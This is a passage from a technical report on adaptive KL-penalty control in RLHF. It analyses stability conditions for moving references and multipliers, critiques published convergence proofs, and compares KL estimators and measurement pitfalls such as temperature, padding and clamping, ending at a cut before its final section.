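Published proofs simplify the problem differently from the model in the previous section. Some describe how the policy's weights change while β stays fixed, others describe how a learned multiplier changes, and one set of theorems concerns entropy instead of KL. None proves that an adaptive β will bring a language model's KL to its target, but they identify conditions that a loop adapting β has to meet.

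### A reference that follows the policy

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replaced the frozen reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own weights. The idea comes from deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a slowly updated copy of the network supplies stable training targets. If θ stands for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference's, each update sets

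θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

With η = 1 the reference is frozen, and with η = 0 it is simply the previous policy.

Their analysis relies on the fact that KL is approximately quadratic for small changes in the weights. If the policy and the reference differ by δ along some direction, the KL is about hδ²/2, where h measures how strongly movement in that direction changes the policy's outputs. (The values of h are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix.) The penalty therefore pulls the policy back with a force of βhδ, like a spring. Let ε be the step size and v the gradient of the reward. The policy moves by ε(v − βhδ), the reference closes a fraction 1 − η of the gap, and the new gap is

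δ_new = (η − εβh) δ + εv

If v and h stay constant, this is a geometric series. It settles when η − εβh is between −1 and 1, and since εβh is positive, the condition that matters is

εβh < 1 + η

for the largest h. When εβh is between η and 1 + η, each step carries the policy past the point where the gap would settle, but the overshoots shrink. Above 1 + η they grow.

The last two columns of the table assume εβh = 0.1.

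| η | Gap oscillates above εβh = | Gap unstable above εβh = | Settled gap, relative to a frozen reference | Continuing drift, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 (frozen) | 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% |

A slowly moving reference barely reduces stability. But the stability condition applies only to the gap between the policy and the reference. The same equations imply that the policy keeps moving after the gap has settled. At every step, the reference moves towards the policy by a fraction 1 − η of the gap, and the policy moves the same distance away.

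With η = 0.99, the policy moves by 1% of the gap per step. Once the gap settles, the policy's distance from its starting point doubles in about 100 steps and grows tenfold in about 900. Under the quadratic approximation, a tenfold increase in distance means a 100-fold increase in KL from the original model, though the approximation would fail before that. A chart of KL against the moving reference would stay flat the whole time. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with the reference updated every 10 steps, which makes this drift about ten times slower.

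Raising β slows the drift but can't reverse it, because the penalty pulls the policy only towards its recent weights. If a controller measured KL from the original model while the penalty used the moving reference, the controller would keep raising β once the KL had passed its target, and the KL would keep rising, but more slowly.

The moving reference improved results on tasks with known answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%. A 3-billion-parameter model with access to a search engine improved its average on seven question-answering sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Drift from the original model is less of a concern on such tasks than with a learned reward model.

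One of the search experiments suggests that the type of penalty matters much more in training than the quadratic approximation implies. A sequence-level penalty discourages each token in proportion to the divergence of that token and all later ones, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence. For a very small gap, the two have the same average gradient, so the analysis can't distinguish them. Yet WARP, an earlier method with a moving reference and a sequence-level penalty, averaged only 10.6% in the experiment. Sequence-level gradients are noisier, and the methods may differ in other ways.

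### When raising β destabilises the policy

With a frozen reference, the stability limit is εβh = 2, the standard limit for gradient descent on a quadratic. A β controller changes β but not the step size ε. If εβh starts at 0.1 in the steepest direction, β can rise 20-fold before the policy step becomes unstable. Ziegler and colleagues' rule, which raises β by at most 2% per update, would take at least 152 updates to reach the limit. The original PPO rule would pass it on the fifth doubling of β.

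Beyond the limit, a larger β raises the KL. At εβh = 2.1, each step multiplies the gap by −1.1, so the KL in that direction grows by 21% per step. The controller then raises β again, which makes the overshoots larger. On a training chart, this could look like a policy drifting because the penalty is too weak. Halving the learning rate would help tell the two apart, because it would quickly reduce a KL caused by overshooting but would only slow ordinary drift.

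Response length also affects the limit. When the penalty adds up over tokens, h does too, so doubling the response length roughly doubles h and halves the β at which the policy reaches the limit. A policy that learns to write longer answers can therefore become unstable at a β that used to be safe. Averaging the penalty over tokens largely avoids this.

The division by 1 + λ that Stooke and colleagues applied to their training objective is a remedy for large multipliers. In RLHF the objective would become

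(E[r] − β KL)/(1 + β)

The quantity εhβ/(1 + β) then has to stay below 2. It is always less than εh, so if εh is below 2, no value of β can destabilise the step. But the reward's weight falls to 1/(1 + β), so the policy learns more slowly when β is large. Stooke and colleagues also suggested letting the controller set u = β/(1 + β) directly, which would give it an actuator with natural limits of 0 and 1, but they left this to future work. They rescaled the objective in all their experiments, including the baselines, so their comparisons don't isolate the effect of rescaling.

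Dividing by 1 + β has little effect at the values of β common in RLHF. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the penalty 9.2 times stronger with the division and 10 times stronger without it. A developer who wanted protection in that range could divide by 1 + β/β₀ instead, with β₀ near the value the run normally needs, which would keep the penalty's weight from exceeding β₀.

### What adaptive optimisers change

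Zhang and Ba's condition assumes a plain gradient step, but language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides the gradient by its recent size. While the reward dominates the gradient, this divisor hardly depends on β, so raising β still brings training closer to the stability limit. Once the penalty dominates, raising β further increases the divisor in proportion, which cancels the effect of the larger penalty on the step.

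Beyond the stability limit, Adam also keeps the policy from diverging. Growing overshoots produce larger gradients, which increase Adam's divisor, so the policy jumps around the reference in steps of roughly the learning rate. The KL then has a floor that no β can lower. If the target is below that floor, the controller keeps raising β without effect, which is another form of windup.

Adam's divisor responds slowly because, with a common setting, it averages over about the last 1,000 steps. A sudden doubling of β takes effect long before the divisor adjusts, while a rise of 2% per update gives it more time to do so. Adam largely cancels any constant factor in the objective, so Stooke and colleagues' rescaling matters mainly just after β changes.

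### The multiplier as an oscillator

An adaptive β can also be treated as a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that KL equals its target. Platt and Barr analysed multipliers of this kind in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues restate their result. To minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, both x and the multiplier λ change continuously:

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = K_I g

In RLHF, x would be the policy's weights, f the negative of the expected reward, g the KL minus its target, and λ the coefficient β. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

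x″ + A x′ + K_I g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The constraint violation g provides the spring force, and the matrix A, which describes the curvature of the objective, provides the friction. Platt and Barr showed that x converges to a point that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction. This is because the sum of the kinetic energy and the spring energy, |x′|²/2 + K_I g²/2, changes at the rate −x′ᵀA x′, which is negative whenever x is moving. The energy falls until x stops, and x can stay at rest only where the spring force is zero.

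The system may oscillate many times before it settles. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations in their runs, with the cost and the multiplier a quarter of a cycle apart, and recognised this as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The multiplier rises as long as the constraint is violated, so it peaks when the violation ends. In RLHF training, the equivalent sign would be a β that peaks just as the KL falls below its target.

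Part of the friction in RLHF comes from the KL penalty. Near the reference policy, ∇²KL is the Fisher matrix, so the penalty adds β times that matrix to A. The penalty therefore adds little friction when β is small, and windup leaves β small at the end of a cold start.

Stooke and colleagues' proportional term adds K_P g to the multiplier. The multiplier's rate of change becomes K_I g + K_P dg/dt, and the equation becomes

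x″ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ) x′ + K_I g ∇g = 0

The new matrix ∇g∇gᵀ can't be negative in any direction, so it never reduces the friction. The solution stays the same, because dg/dt is zero once x stops moving. In a one-dimensional version of the equation, a derivative term, by contrast, acts like extra mass, which slows the swings without adding friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

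Another classic method adds a multiple of g² to the objective. This produces the same extra friction plus a term proportional to g∇²g. If ∇²KL is positive, that term increases the friction when the KL is above target and reduces it when the KL is below. A squared penalty that acts only on high KL values, like the one in the neuromodulation paper, keeps the increase without the reduction.

The Gaussian case shows how large these effects are. Suppose the policy can shift its average reward by m at a KL of m²/2. For a target of 6 nats per sequence, m is 3.46 and β is 0.29. A small deviation u from that value of m follows

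u″ + (0.29 + 12 K_P) u′ + 12 K_I u = 0

With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, u oscillates, and each swing is 24% as large as the one before. A proportional gain of only 0.034 removes the oscillation and makes the deviation decay 2.4 times as fast.

Near the target, adding errors to log β instead of β changes only the gain. A rule that adds K times the relative error to log β behaves like the additive rule with K_I = Kβ/target, and it starts to oscillate at the same gain as the model in the previous section.

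These results are harder to apply far from the target. When training begins, the policy equals the reference and the KL is at its minimum, so ∇KL is zero. The spring force and the friction from the proportional term both contain ∇KL, so both are zero too. A stability result for small deviations around the target therefore doesn't cover the first overshoot, which may be the largest of the training run.

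### Momentum and negative damping

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, studied a slightly more general rule, which they call νPI. It smooths the error e before applying the proportional gain:

ξ ← ν ξ + (1 − ν) e

λ = λ₀ + κ_p ξ + κ_i × (sum of e)

With ν = 0, this is ordinary proportional–integral control. They proved that two popular forms of momentum, Polyak's and Nesterov's, are special cases. Momentum adds part of the previous change to each new one, which often speeds up ordinary minimisation. For the proof, they wrote each method as a formula for the next multiplier, matched the coefficients, and checked that the first steps agree.

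For Polyak momentum with step size s and momentum b, the matching gains are

κ_i = s/(1 − b)

κ_p = −s b/(1 − b)²

With s = 0.01 and b = 0.9, the integral gain is 0.1 and the proportional gain is −0.9. Momentum therefore makes the integral action ten times stronger and adds a negative proportional term, which reduces damping. With Nesterov momentum, the proportional gain is −0.81. A developer can easily add this term by accident by making log β a trainable parameter and using an optimiser with momentum. The resulting controller continues to raise β after the KL has started to fall.

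Sohrabi and colleagues also calculated how the damping depends on κ_p for a convex quadratic objective with linear constraints. With one variable, curvature h and a constraint of slope c, deviations change as exp(zt), where

z = ½ [−(h + κ_p c²) ± √((h + κ_p c²)² − 4c²κ_i)]

The deviations die out if h + κ_p c² is positive, and they do so without oscillating if the expression under the square root is also non-negative. If h and κ_p are both zero, z is purely imaginary and the deviations oscillate forever. Because a KL constraint is curved, the formula applies only to small deviations around the target, for which it gives the gain of 0.034 in the Gaussian example.

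In one of their experiments beyond the quadratic case, they trained an image classifier while limiting each constrained layer to 30% of its possible connections. Plain gradient ascent on the multipliers overshot, leaving the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. With κ_p = 8, νPI kept every layer between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. This suggests that proportional damping can work in a neural network, which the eigenvalue calculation doesn't cover.

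Sohrabi and colleagues found that smoothing hurt in one task and helped in another. In a noise-free classification problem, only νPI converged to the correct multipliers. It converged over the widest range of gains with ν = 0, and no setting they tried converged with ν = 0.9. In a fairness task with noisy training, the proportional term amplified the noise when ν = 0 and made the multipliers unstable, even though the researchers measured the constraints on the whole training set. With ν = 0.99, νPI met the constraints faster than gradient ascent and reached a higher training accuracy (92.4% versus 89%). A KL controller also has noisy readings, so it may need some smoothing, but heavy smoothing can cancel the damping that the proportional term is meant to provide.

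Sohrabi and colleagues treat the model's optimiser as a black box and assume that a larger multiplier reduces the violation. This assumption is weak in most circumstances and makes their rule compatible with any optimiser, but the assumption fails when β is so large that the policy step is unstable.

### Why proofs often need a slow multiplier

Stooke and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. The reason is easiest to see with exact optima. If β changes very slowly, the policy has time to reach the optimum for each value of β, and the value of the constrained problem depends on β alone:

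D(β) = max over π of {E[r] − β(KL − target)} = β log Z + β × target

The slope of D is the target minus the KL of the optimal policy. Its second derivative is Var(r)/β³, by the sensitivity formula in the previous section, and this is never negative. D is therefore shaped like a bowl, and at the bottom the KL equals its target. The integral rule

β ← β + K_I (KL − target)

is gradient descent on D, so with small enough steps it must reach the bottom, provided that some β produces the target KL.

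The argument fails if β changes as fast as the policy, because the measured KL then partly reflects earlier values of β. It therefore doesn't give the slope of D at the current β, and the update may move β in the wrong direction.

A slow multiplier is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Platt and Barr's energy argument holds for a multiplier of any speed, but it requires continuous time and positive friction. Stooke and colleagues point out that with a slow multiplier, many policy updates may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. This is a serious drawback for RLHF, because a run of 500 updates might end long before a multiplier slow enough for the proof reached the right value. Stooke and colleagues suggest that control theory might relax the requirement for a slow multiplier, but they don't prove that it does.

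### Convexity disappears in the network's weights

The exact-optimum argument treats the policy as an arbitrary probability distribution. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities and KL is convex, so for each positive β the objective has a single peak. But training adjusts a neural network's weights rather than the probabilities directly, and the same objective can have a very different shape as a function of the weights.

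A network with one weight, w, is a simple example of this. Suppose it chooses the correct one of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the reference is right half the time. The KL then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. A convex function over all values of w has no upper bound unless it is constant, so the KL isn't convex in w. At β = 0.3, the optimal success rate is 96.6%. The friction A is positive there but negative above 98.7%, so Platt and Barr's condition holds near the solution but fails after a modest overshoot.

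In this example the objective still has only one peak. With a larger network it can have several, and then some KL targets may be impossible to hold. Suppose the best rewards a network can achieve are 1 at a KL of 2 nats per sequence, 2.5 at 6 nats and 5 at 10 nats. The 6-nat policy beats the 2-nat policy only if β is below 0.375, and it beats the 10-nat policy only if β is above 0.625, so no β makes it the best of the three. If the policy always moved to the best option, an integral controller with a target of 6 nats would make it alternate between 2 and 10 nats.

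This can't happen if the policy can be any distribution. A half-and-half mixture of the two outer policies would earn a reward of 3 at a KL of 6 nats or less, so the best reward at 6 nats would be at least 3. But the network may not be able to represent that mixture. A proportional term can sometimes help, because K_P ∇g∇gᵀ may outweigh negative friction in the direction that changes the KL. It adds nothing in directions that leave the KL unchanged.

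Sohrabi and colleagues describe neural network training as a *nonconvex–concave* problem because the objective is nonconvex in the weights but always linear in the multipliers. The convergence guarantees they cite for such problems are local and rely on idealised assumptions. These guarantees can support the claim that a well-tuned loop returns to its target after a small disturbance, but not that it reaches the target from any starting point.

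### EntroPIC's convergence theorems

Yang and colleagues published convergence theorems for EntroPIC, which uses a coefficient α to shift weight towards positive advantages when entropy is above its target and towards negative advantages when it is below. According to the first theorem, proportional control is enough to bring entropy to its target when training is *on-policy*, meaning that the samples come from the current policy. According to the second, *off-policy* training, which uses samples from an earlier policy, also needs integral action.

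The proofs assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state and that all correct actions have the same advantage, as do all wrong ones. For a small update, the change in entropy is then approximately

ΔH = d − Cα

where d is the change that would occur without the controller and C is a positive gain. With α = K_p e, where e is the entropy minus its target, the error follows

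e_new = (1 − CK_p) e + d

If d is zero and CK_p is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks to zero. Yang and colleagues justify d = 0 by considering a policy whose entropy has already settled at the target. The error and α are then both zero, so d must be too. But the proof uses d = 0 at every step, which assumes part of what it is meant to prove.

Their own experiments contradict that assumption, because entropy fell continually without control. If d is a negative constant, the error settles at d/(CK_p), the usual steady-state error of proportional control, and the entropy stays below its target. The off-policy theorem includes a similar constant, caused by the mismatch between the two policies, and correctly shows that integral action removes it. The theorems therefore differ mostly because the first one leaves out d. With a steady downward drift, both kinds of training need integral action.

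The published settings use K_p = 1 and a target entropy of 0.1 nats per token. Because entropy can't be negative, the error can't go below −0.1, so the proportional term alone could reduce the weight on positive advantages by at most 10%. Yang and colleagues' default controller also has an integral gain of 0.01, so its on-policy success doesn't show that proportional control would have been enough. In their off-policy test, proportional control failed to hold the entropy, but the full controller succeeded. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 49.3% without control, 52.2% with proportional control and 54.7% with both terms.

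The proofs also depend on positive samples lowering entropy, which they don't always do. If a policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 90% of the time, reinforcing the correct answer brings the two probabilities closer together and raises entropy. The proof doesn't cover this case because it applies the positive advantage to every action. If this case came up often, the controller would push entropy the wrong way.

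In practice, Yang and colleagues adjust only tokens with a probability above 95%. This largely solves the problem, since making an almost certain token more likely always lowers the entropy. Their proof for this version has a separate error. It calculates the gain from pairs of different tokens that are both above the threshold, but only one token per position can exceed 95%, so the printed formula gives zero. Comparing each high-probability token with all its alternatives gives a positive gain and would repair the argument.

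The training code differs from the theorems in two other ways. The theorems apply to the entropy in a single state, while the controller uses one α based on an average, so the average can be on target while the policy is nearly deterministic on some prompts and very random on others. The code also limits α to between −1 and 1 but lets the sum of errors grow without limit, which allows windup. If the entropy averaged 0.2 above target for 1,000 steps, the integral term would reach 2. If the entropy then stayed 0.05 below target, α would remain at its limit of 1 for about 1,900 steps, nearly the length of a full run in the paper's main experiments (2,000 steps).

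The conclusions about which terms a controller needs don't transfer directly to KL. In EntroPIC's equations, a constant α keeps changing the entropy at every step, so the entropy would oscillate forever under integral action alone, and all the damping comes from the proportional term. With a frozen reference and a constant β, the policy approaches an optimum and stops, which provides some damping even for a purely integral rule.

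EntroPIC also doesn't limit the KL. Yang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their experiments, and a policy can drift far from the reference while its entropy stays steady. Suppose the reference gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and training swaps the two probabilities. The entropy is 0.33 nats before and after, so a controller with that entropy as its target would measure no error at the end, although the KL from the reference has risen from 0 to 1.76 nats.

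## Errors in measuring the divergence

An adaptive controller brings the measured KL to the target, so a measurement error leaves the actual KL off target, just as a thermostat next to a radiator leaves the rest of the house cold. Integral action doesn't correct this error because it only removes the gap between the measured KL and the target. Computing the KL exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from sampled text. The estimate depends on the formula, the unit, the sampling settings and the software that generates the text.

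### Three estimators

Suppose the policy samples a token to which it gives probability π and the reference gives probability π_ref, and let w = π_ref/π. Most code uses one of three estimators from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper:

k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)²/2

k3 = w − 1 − log w

If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, then w is 0.5 and log w is −0.693. So k1 is 0.693, k2 is 0.693²/2 = 0.240, and k3 is 0.5 − 1 + 0.693 = 0.193. One token can't show which estimator is right, because KL is an average over samples. The next table adds the only other token the policy could have chosen.

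| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true KL is 0.144 nats. The estimators k1 and k3 are *unbiased*, meaning they are correct on average, while k2 is 12% too high here. k3 equals k1 plus the term w − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and cancels much of the noise. In this example, the standard deviation of a single reading is 0.55 for k1 and 0.05 for k3.

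Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared k1, k2 and k3 on an artificial problem with 100 possible responses. k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1 with few samples, but k2 did worse than k1 with many, because averaging doesn't remove k2's bias.

k3 is less reliable when the policy has almost abandoned a token that the reference still uses. Suppose that at every position the reference chooses A 86% of the time and B 14% of the time, but the policy chooses B only once in a million tokens. The KL is 0.151 nats per token, close to Zhou's target of 0.15 for Pixelis. A batch of 256 responses with 200 tokens each has 51,200 tokens, and about 95% of such batches contain no B at all. In those batches k1 gives 0.151, but k3 gives only 0.011. In most of the others, a single B raises the k3 reading to about 2.7.

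The k3 reading is still correct on average, but a controller that clips its error would cut β after 19 batches out of 20. Smoothing only partly solves this. With a moving average that keeps 90% of its old value, the reading stays above target for about seven updates after each rare batch and then falls below it, so β still declines overall. In general, k3 underestimates the divergence by the total reference probability of the tokens missing from the sample. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that its variance can be infinite. Because reinforcement learning often makes a policy more certain, k1 is worth recording alongside k3.

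### Measuring the KL and penalising it

Training code uses the KL both as a measurement for the controller and as a penalty that changes the policy. The two can use different estimators, and the measurement exists even without a penalty. Lambert shows the log of a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with β = 0, in which the measured KL rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs.

Code can apply the penalty in two ways. It can subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat the estimate as a fixed number (*in the reward*), or it can add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate it (*as a loss*). The correct gradient generally needs both parts:

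∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The first term describes how the estimate changes for a given sample, and the second describes how the policy's choice of samples changes. Using the estimate as a loss gives only the first term, and using it in the reward gives only the second.

The derivative of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero over samples from π. k1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is included in the reward, but as a loss it only adds noise and doesn't restrain the policy. k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its derivative is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which averages to the correct gradient. k3 as a loss, the usual choice in GRPO, follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is an average over samples from the reference policy.

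*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The third column of the table gives the derivative of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of token A in the two-token example above.

| Penalty | Average gradient | In the example | Training by Shah and colleagues |
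|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | 0.275 | Stable |
| k1 as a loss | Zero | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 as a loss | Correct | 0.275 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus that of the opposite KL | 0.025 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 as a loss | That of the opposite KL | 0.250 | Stable |

An adaptive controller can't work with k1 as a loss, because β has no systematic effect on the KL. If the KL is above target, the controller keeps raising β, which only makes the gradient noisier. The Llama model was unstable at every β except 0.1. In Tang and Munos's toy problem, the KL grew during training that was supposed to minimise it.

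k3 in the reward is worse, because the penalty can push in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.25. The k3 penalty is 0.58 for choosing A and 0.02 for choosing B, so training makes A rarer still, and the penalty on A grows as it does. A controller that responded by raising β would speed up the divergence. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, and this reversal of sign may be part of the explanation.

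### How much the opposite KL matters

The k3 loss does restrain the policy, but it weights tokens differently from the correct penalty. For each sampled token, the correct penalty multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π_ref), whereas the k3 loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. These factors are 4.6 and 0.99 when the policy gives a token 100 times the reference's probability, and −4.6 and −99 when it gives a token one-hundredth of the reference's probability. Liu and colleagues point out that the k3 loss is therefore too weak on tokens that have become much more likely than under the reference, and can cause extremely large updates on tokens that have become much less likely.

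Training also stops at a different policy. According to Tang and Munos, the optimum becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example from the start of the report, with β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 and a KL of 0.49 nats per sequence, compared with 0.30 for the correct penalty. A controller that measured the KL correctly and had a target of 0.30 would raise β to about 1.3. The expected reward would then be 1.05, only slightly below the best possible value of 1.06 at that KL. An adaptive β can therefore hide most of the error in the penalty when the divergence is small.

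Experimental results are consistent with this. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and the k3 loss and the correct token-level penalty reached similar rewards at the same KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model solely to minimise its KL from a 70-billion-parameter one, so that training started far from the reference. The correct penalty reduced the KL steadily, while the k3 loss made little progress.

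Shah and colleagues found a larger difference in accuracy. After 250 steps with β = 0.05, models trained with k1 in the reward were more accurate on every benchmark than models trained with the k3 loss. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the corresponding improvements were 15.9% and 3.7%. They conclude that penalties with correct gradients should be the default.

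However, Shah and colleagues compared the methods at the same β, not at the same KL. Lower values of β generally gave higher scores in their runs, and the k3 loss kept the policy closer to the reference, as measured by the KL in the opposite direction. Using k1 in the reward may therefore score better partly because it restrains the policy less. They write that their measurements of KL and entropy don't directly explain the gap.

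### Totals and averages

A KL target is ambiguous without its unit, which may be nats per token or nats per sequence. Zhou's target of 0.15 nats per token allows 30 nats for a 200-token response, five times the 6 nats per sequence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for descriptiveness. At 30 nats, a typical response is about ten trillion times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

The unit also determines what happens when responses get longer. If they grow from 200 to 1,000 tokens, a controller with the per-token target can hold its reading at 0.15 nats while the sequence total, the only one of the two measures in the RLHF objective, rises from 30 to 150 nats. The per-token target limits how unusual each choice of word can be, but not how unlikely the whole response can be. To limit the whole response to 30 nats, a controller with a sequence target would have to force the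 average down to 0.03 nats per token.

There are also two ways to calculate a per-token average. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 20, and another has 900 tokens and a log-ratio of 90. Averaging the two per-token rates, 0.2 and 0.1, gives 0.15. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.11. With a target of 0.13, the controller would raise β under the first method and lower it under the second.

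Unit mistakes can also affect the penalty's gradient. The sequence KL is the expected sum of the KLs at each position, but adding up the gradients of those KLs gives only part of its gradient, because each token also influences which tokens come later. Suppose two opening words are equally likely under both models, but the models agree on the text that follows the first and differ by 5 nats on the text that follows the second. A penalty on the sequence total discourages the second opening, while a token-level loss changes only the text that follows it.

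In Tang and Munos's experiment with the 70-billion-parameter reference, the full sequence gradient reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss, and lowering the gradient's variance sped up the reduction further. Zhang and Ba recommend token-level penalties for long reasoning tasks with reliable rewards. The two findings are compatible because Tang and Munos measured KL, while Zhang and Ba measured accuracy. A token-level penalty still has a drawback for a controller that targets the sequence-level KL, because β affects part of that KL only indirectly.

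### Adding up the likeliest tokens exactly

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so code could compute the exact KL at each position instead of estimating it from the sampled token alone. But modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and storing both models' probabilities for all of them takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba's *top-k* estimator adds up the exact contributions of only the k most likely tokens, then draws one token at random from the rest and weights it to represent all of them. They prove that, with a small correction term, the estimates of both the KL and its gradient are unbiased for any k.

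They also corrected the estimators that use a single sampled token. Multiplying k3 by the ratio of π to a frozen copy of π leaves its value unchanged, because the ratio is 1, but adds the missing part of the gradient. Multiplying a frozen copy of k1 by the same ratio gives a simpler estimator, which they call K4. Both estimators have unbiased values and gradients at each position, so the controller and the penalty can use the same formula.

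Zhang and Ba tested top-k with k = 32 in the search-engine experiment described earlier, using their moving reference throughout.

| Token-level penalty | Average accuracy on seven question sets |
|---|---|
| k3 as a loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k, correct KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k, opposite KL | 42.3% |
| Top-k, correct KL with a deliberate gradient bias | 42.5% |

The k3 loss and the loss in the third row penalise the same divergence, so the gain of 7.5 points comes from less noise and from information about more tokens. The loss in the last row adds a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens, which encourages variety. These results weaken the case for always using the correct gradient, because the opposite KL and the deliberately biased version both did better than the unbiased one. They don't weaken the case for measuring the KL accurately, because a controller can use an unbiased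 estimate whichever penalty the developer chooses.

The exact sum also avoids the problem of rare tokens. In the example with the 14% token that the policy no longer produces, summing over both tokens gives 0.151 in every batch. Some randomness remains because the preceding text is still a sample.

### Negative readings

KL divergence is never negative, but a k1 reading can be. In the two-token example, half of all single-token readings are −0.405. An average over a large batch should be positive, though, and if it stays negative, the samples probably don't come from the distribution whose probabilities the code is using. If they come from some other distribution q, the average k1 reading is

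E_q[log π − log π_ref] = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π)

This is negative whenever q is closer to the reference than to the policy.

Sampling settings can cause this. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and other settings remove unlikely tokens. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the effect of sampling at a low temperature but calculating log-probabilities at temperature 1.

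| Temperature | Share of samples that are A | k1 reading, nats per token | True KL at that temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 0.7 | 77% | 0.059 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 84% | −0.042 | 0.263 |
| Always the likeliest token | 100% | −0.251 | 0 |

Over 24 tokens, the last row gives a total of −6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' rule clips the error, so with a target of 6 nats it cuts β by 2%, as it would for a reading of 4 nats. If the policy becomes even less certain than the reference, the reading falls further and β keeps falling, so the controller weakens the penalty as the policy moves away from the reference. If the policy is more certain than the reference, the same mistake makes the reading too high, and β rises too far.

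Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a related fault. The OpenAI code behind Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, which Hugging Face reproduced, divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature before calculating log-probabilities. In an informal test without this division, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. Both results would be expected if the penalty understated the divergence, as it does in the middle rows of the table, but Hugging Face did not investigate the cause.

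An easy but poor fix is to replace negative values with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF codebase, does this, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. Doing this for each token in the first two-token example raises the average reading from 0.144 to 0.347. The relative error is greater at small divergences. If the policy gives both tokens 0.5 and the reference gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the average reading is about ten times the true KL. A controller using that reading would hold the policy much closer to the reference than the developer intended.

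Switching to k3 would also hide the fault, because k3 is never negative. In the last row of the temperature table it gives 0.034, which looks like an ordinary small KL. It is safer to leave k1 unclamped, stop adapting β when the batch average stays negative, and look for the cause.

### Padding and the end of a response

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which should not count towards the KL. Suppose the target is 0.15 nats per token, and a 200-token response meets it but is followed by 800 padding tokens. If the code gives the padding a log-ratio of zero but divides by all 1,000 positions, it measures only 0.03 nats per token, and the controller wrongly lowers β.

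If the code includes the actual log-probabilities of padding tokens, the measured divergence can be negative. For example, a difference of −0.05 nats at each of 800 padded positions adds −40 nats, so a true total of 30 nats is measured as −10.

Hugging Face found several places where padding could cause errors. The original code corrects the position numbers of the real tokens so that padding doesn't shift them. In Hugging Face's version, the engineers had to supply corrected positions when calculating log-probabilities but not when generating text, because the generation function already corrects them. They noted in a code comment that generation collapsed when they supplied the positions there too.

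The two codebases also treat the end of a response differently. OpenAI's 2019 code always samples 24 tokens, even if the model produces an end-of-text token earlier, while Hugging Face's generation function normally stops at that token. A target of 6 nats per sequence therefore covers 24 tokens in OpenAI's code and possibly fewer in Hugging Face's. Anyone who copies a target from one codebase to another needs to check where responses end as well as the unit.

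### Text from a different engine or an older policy

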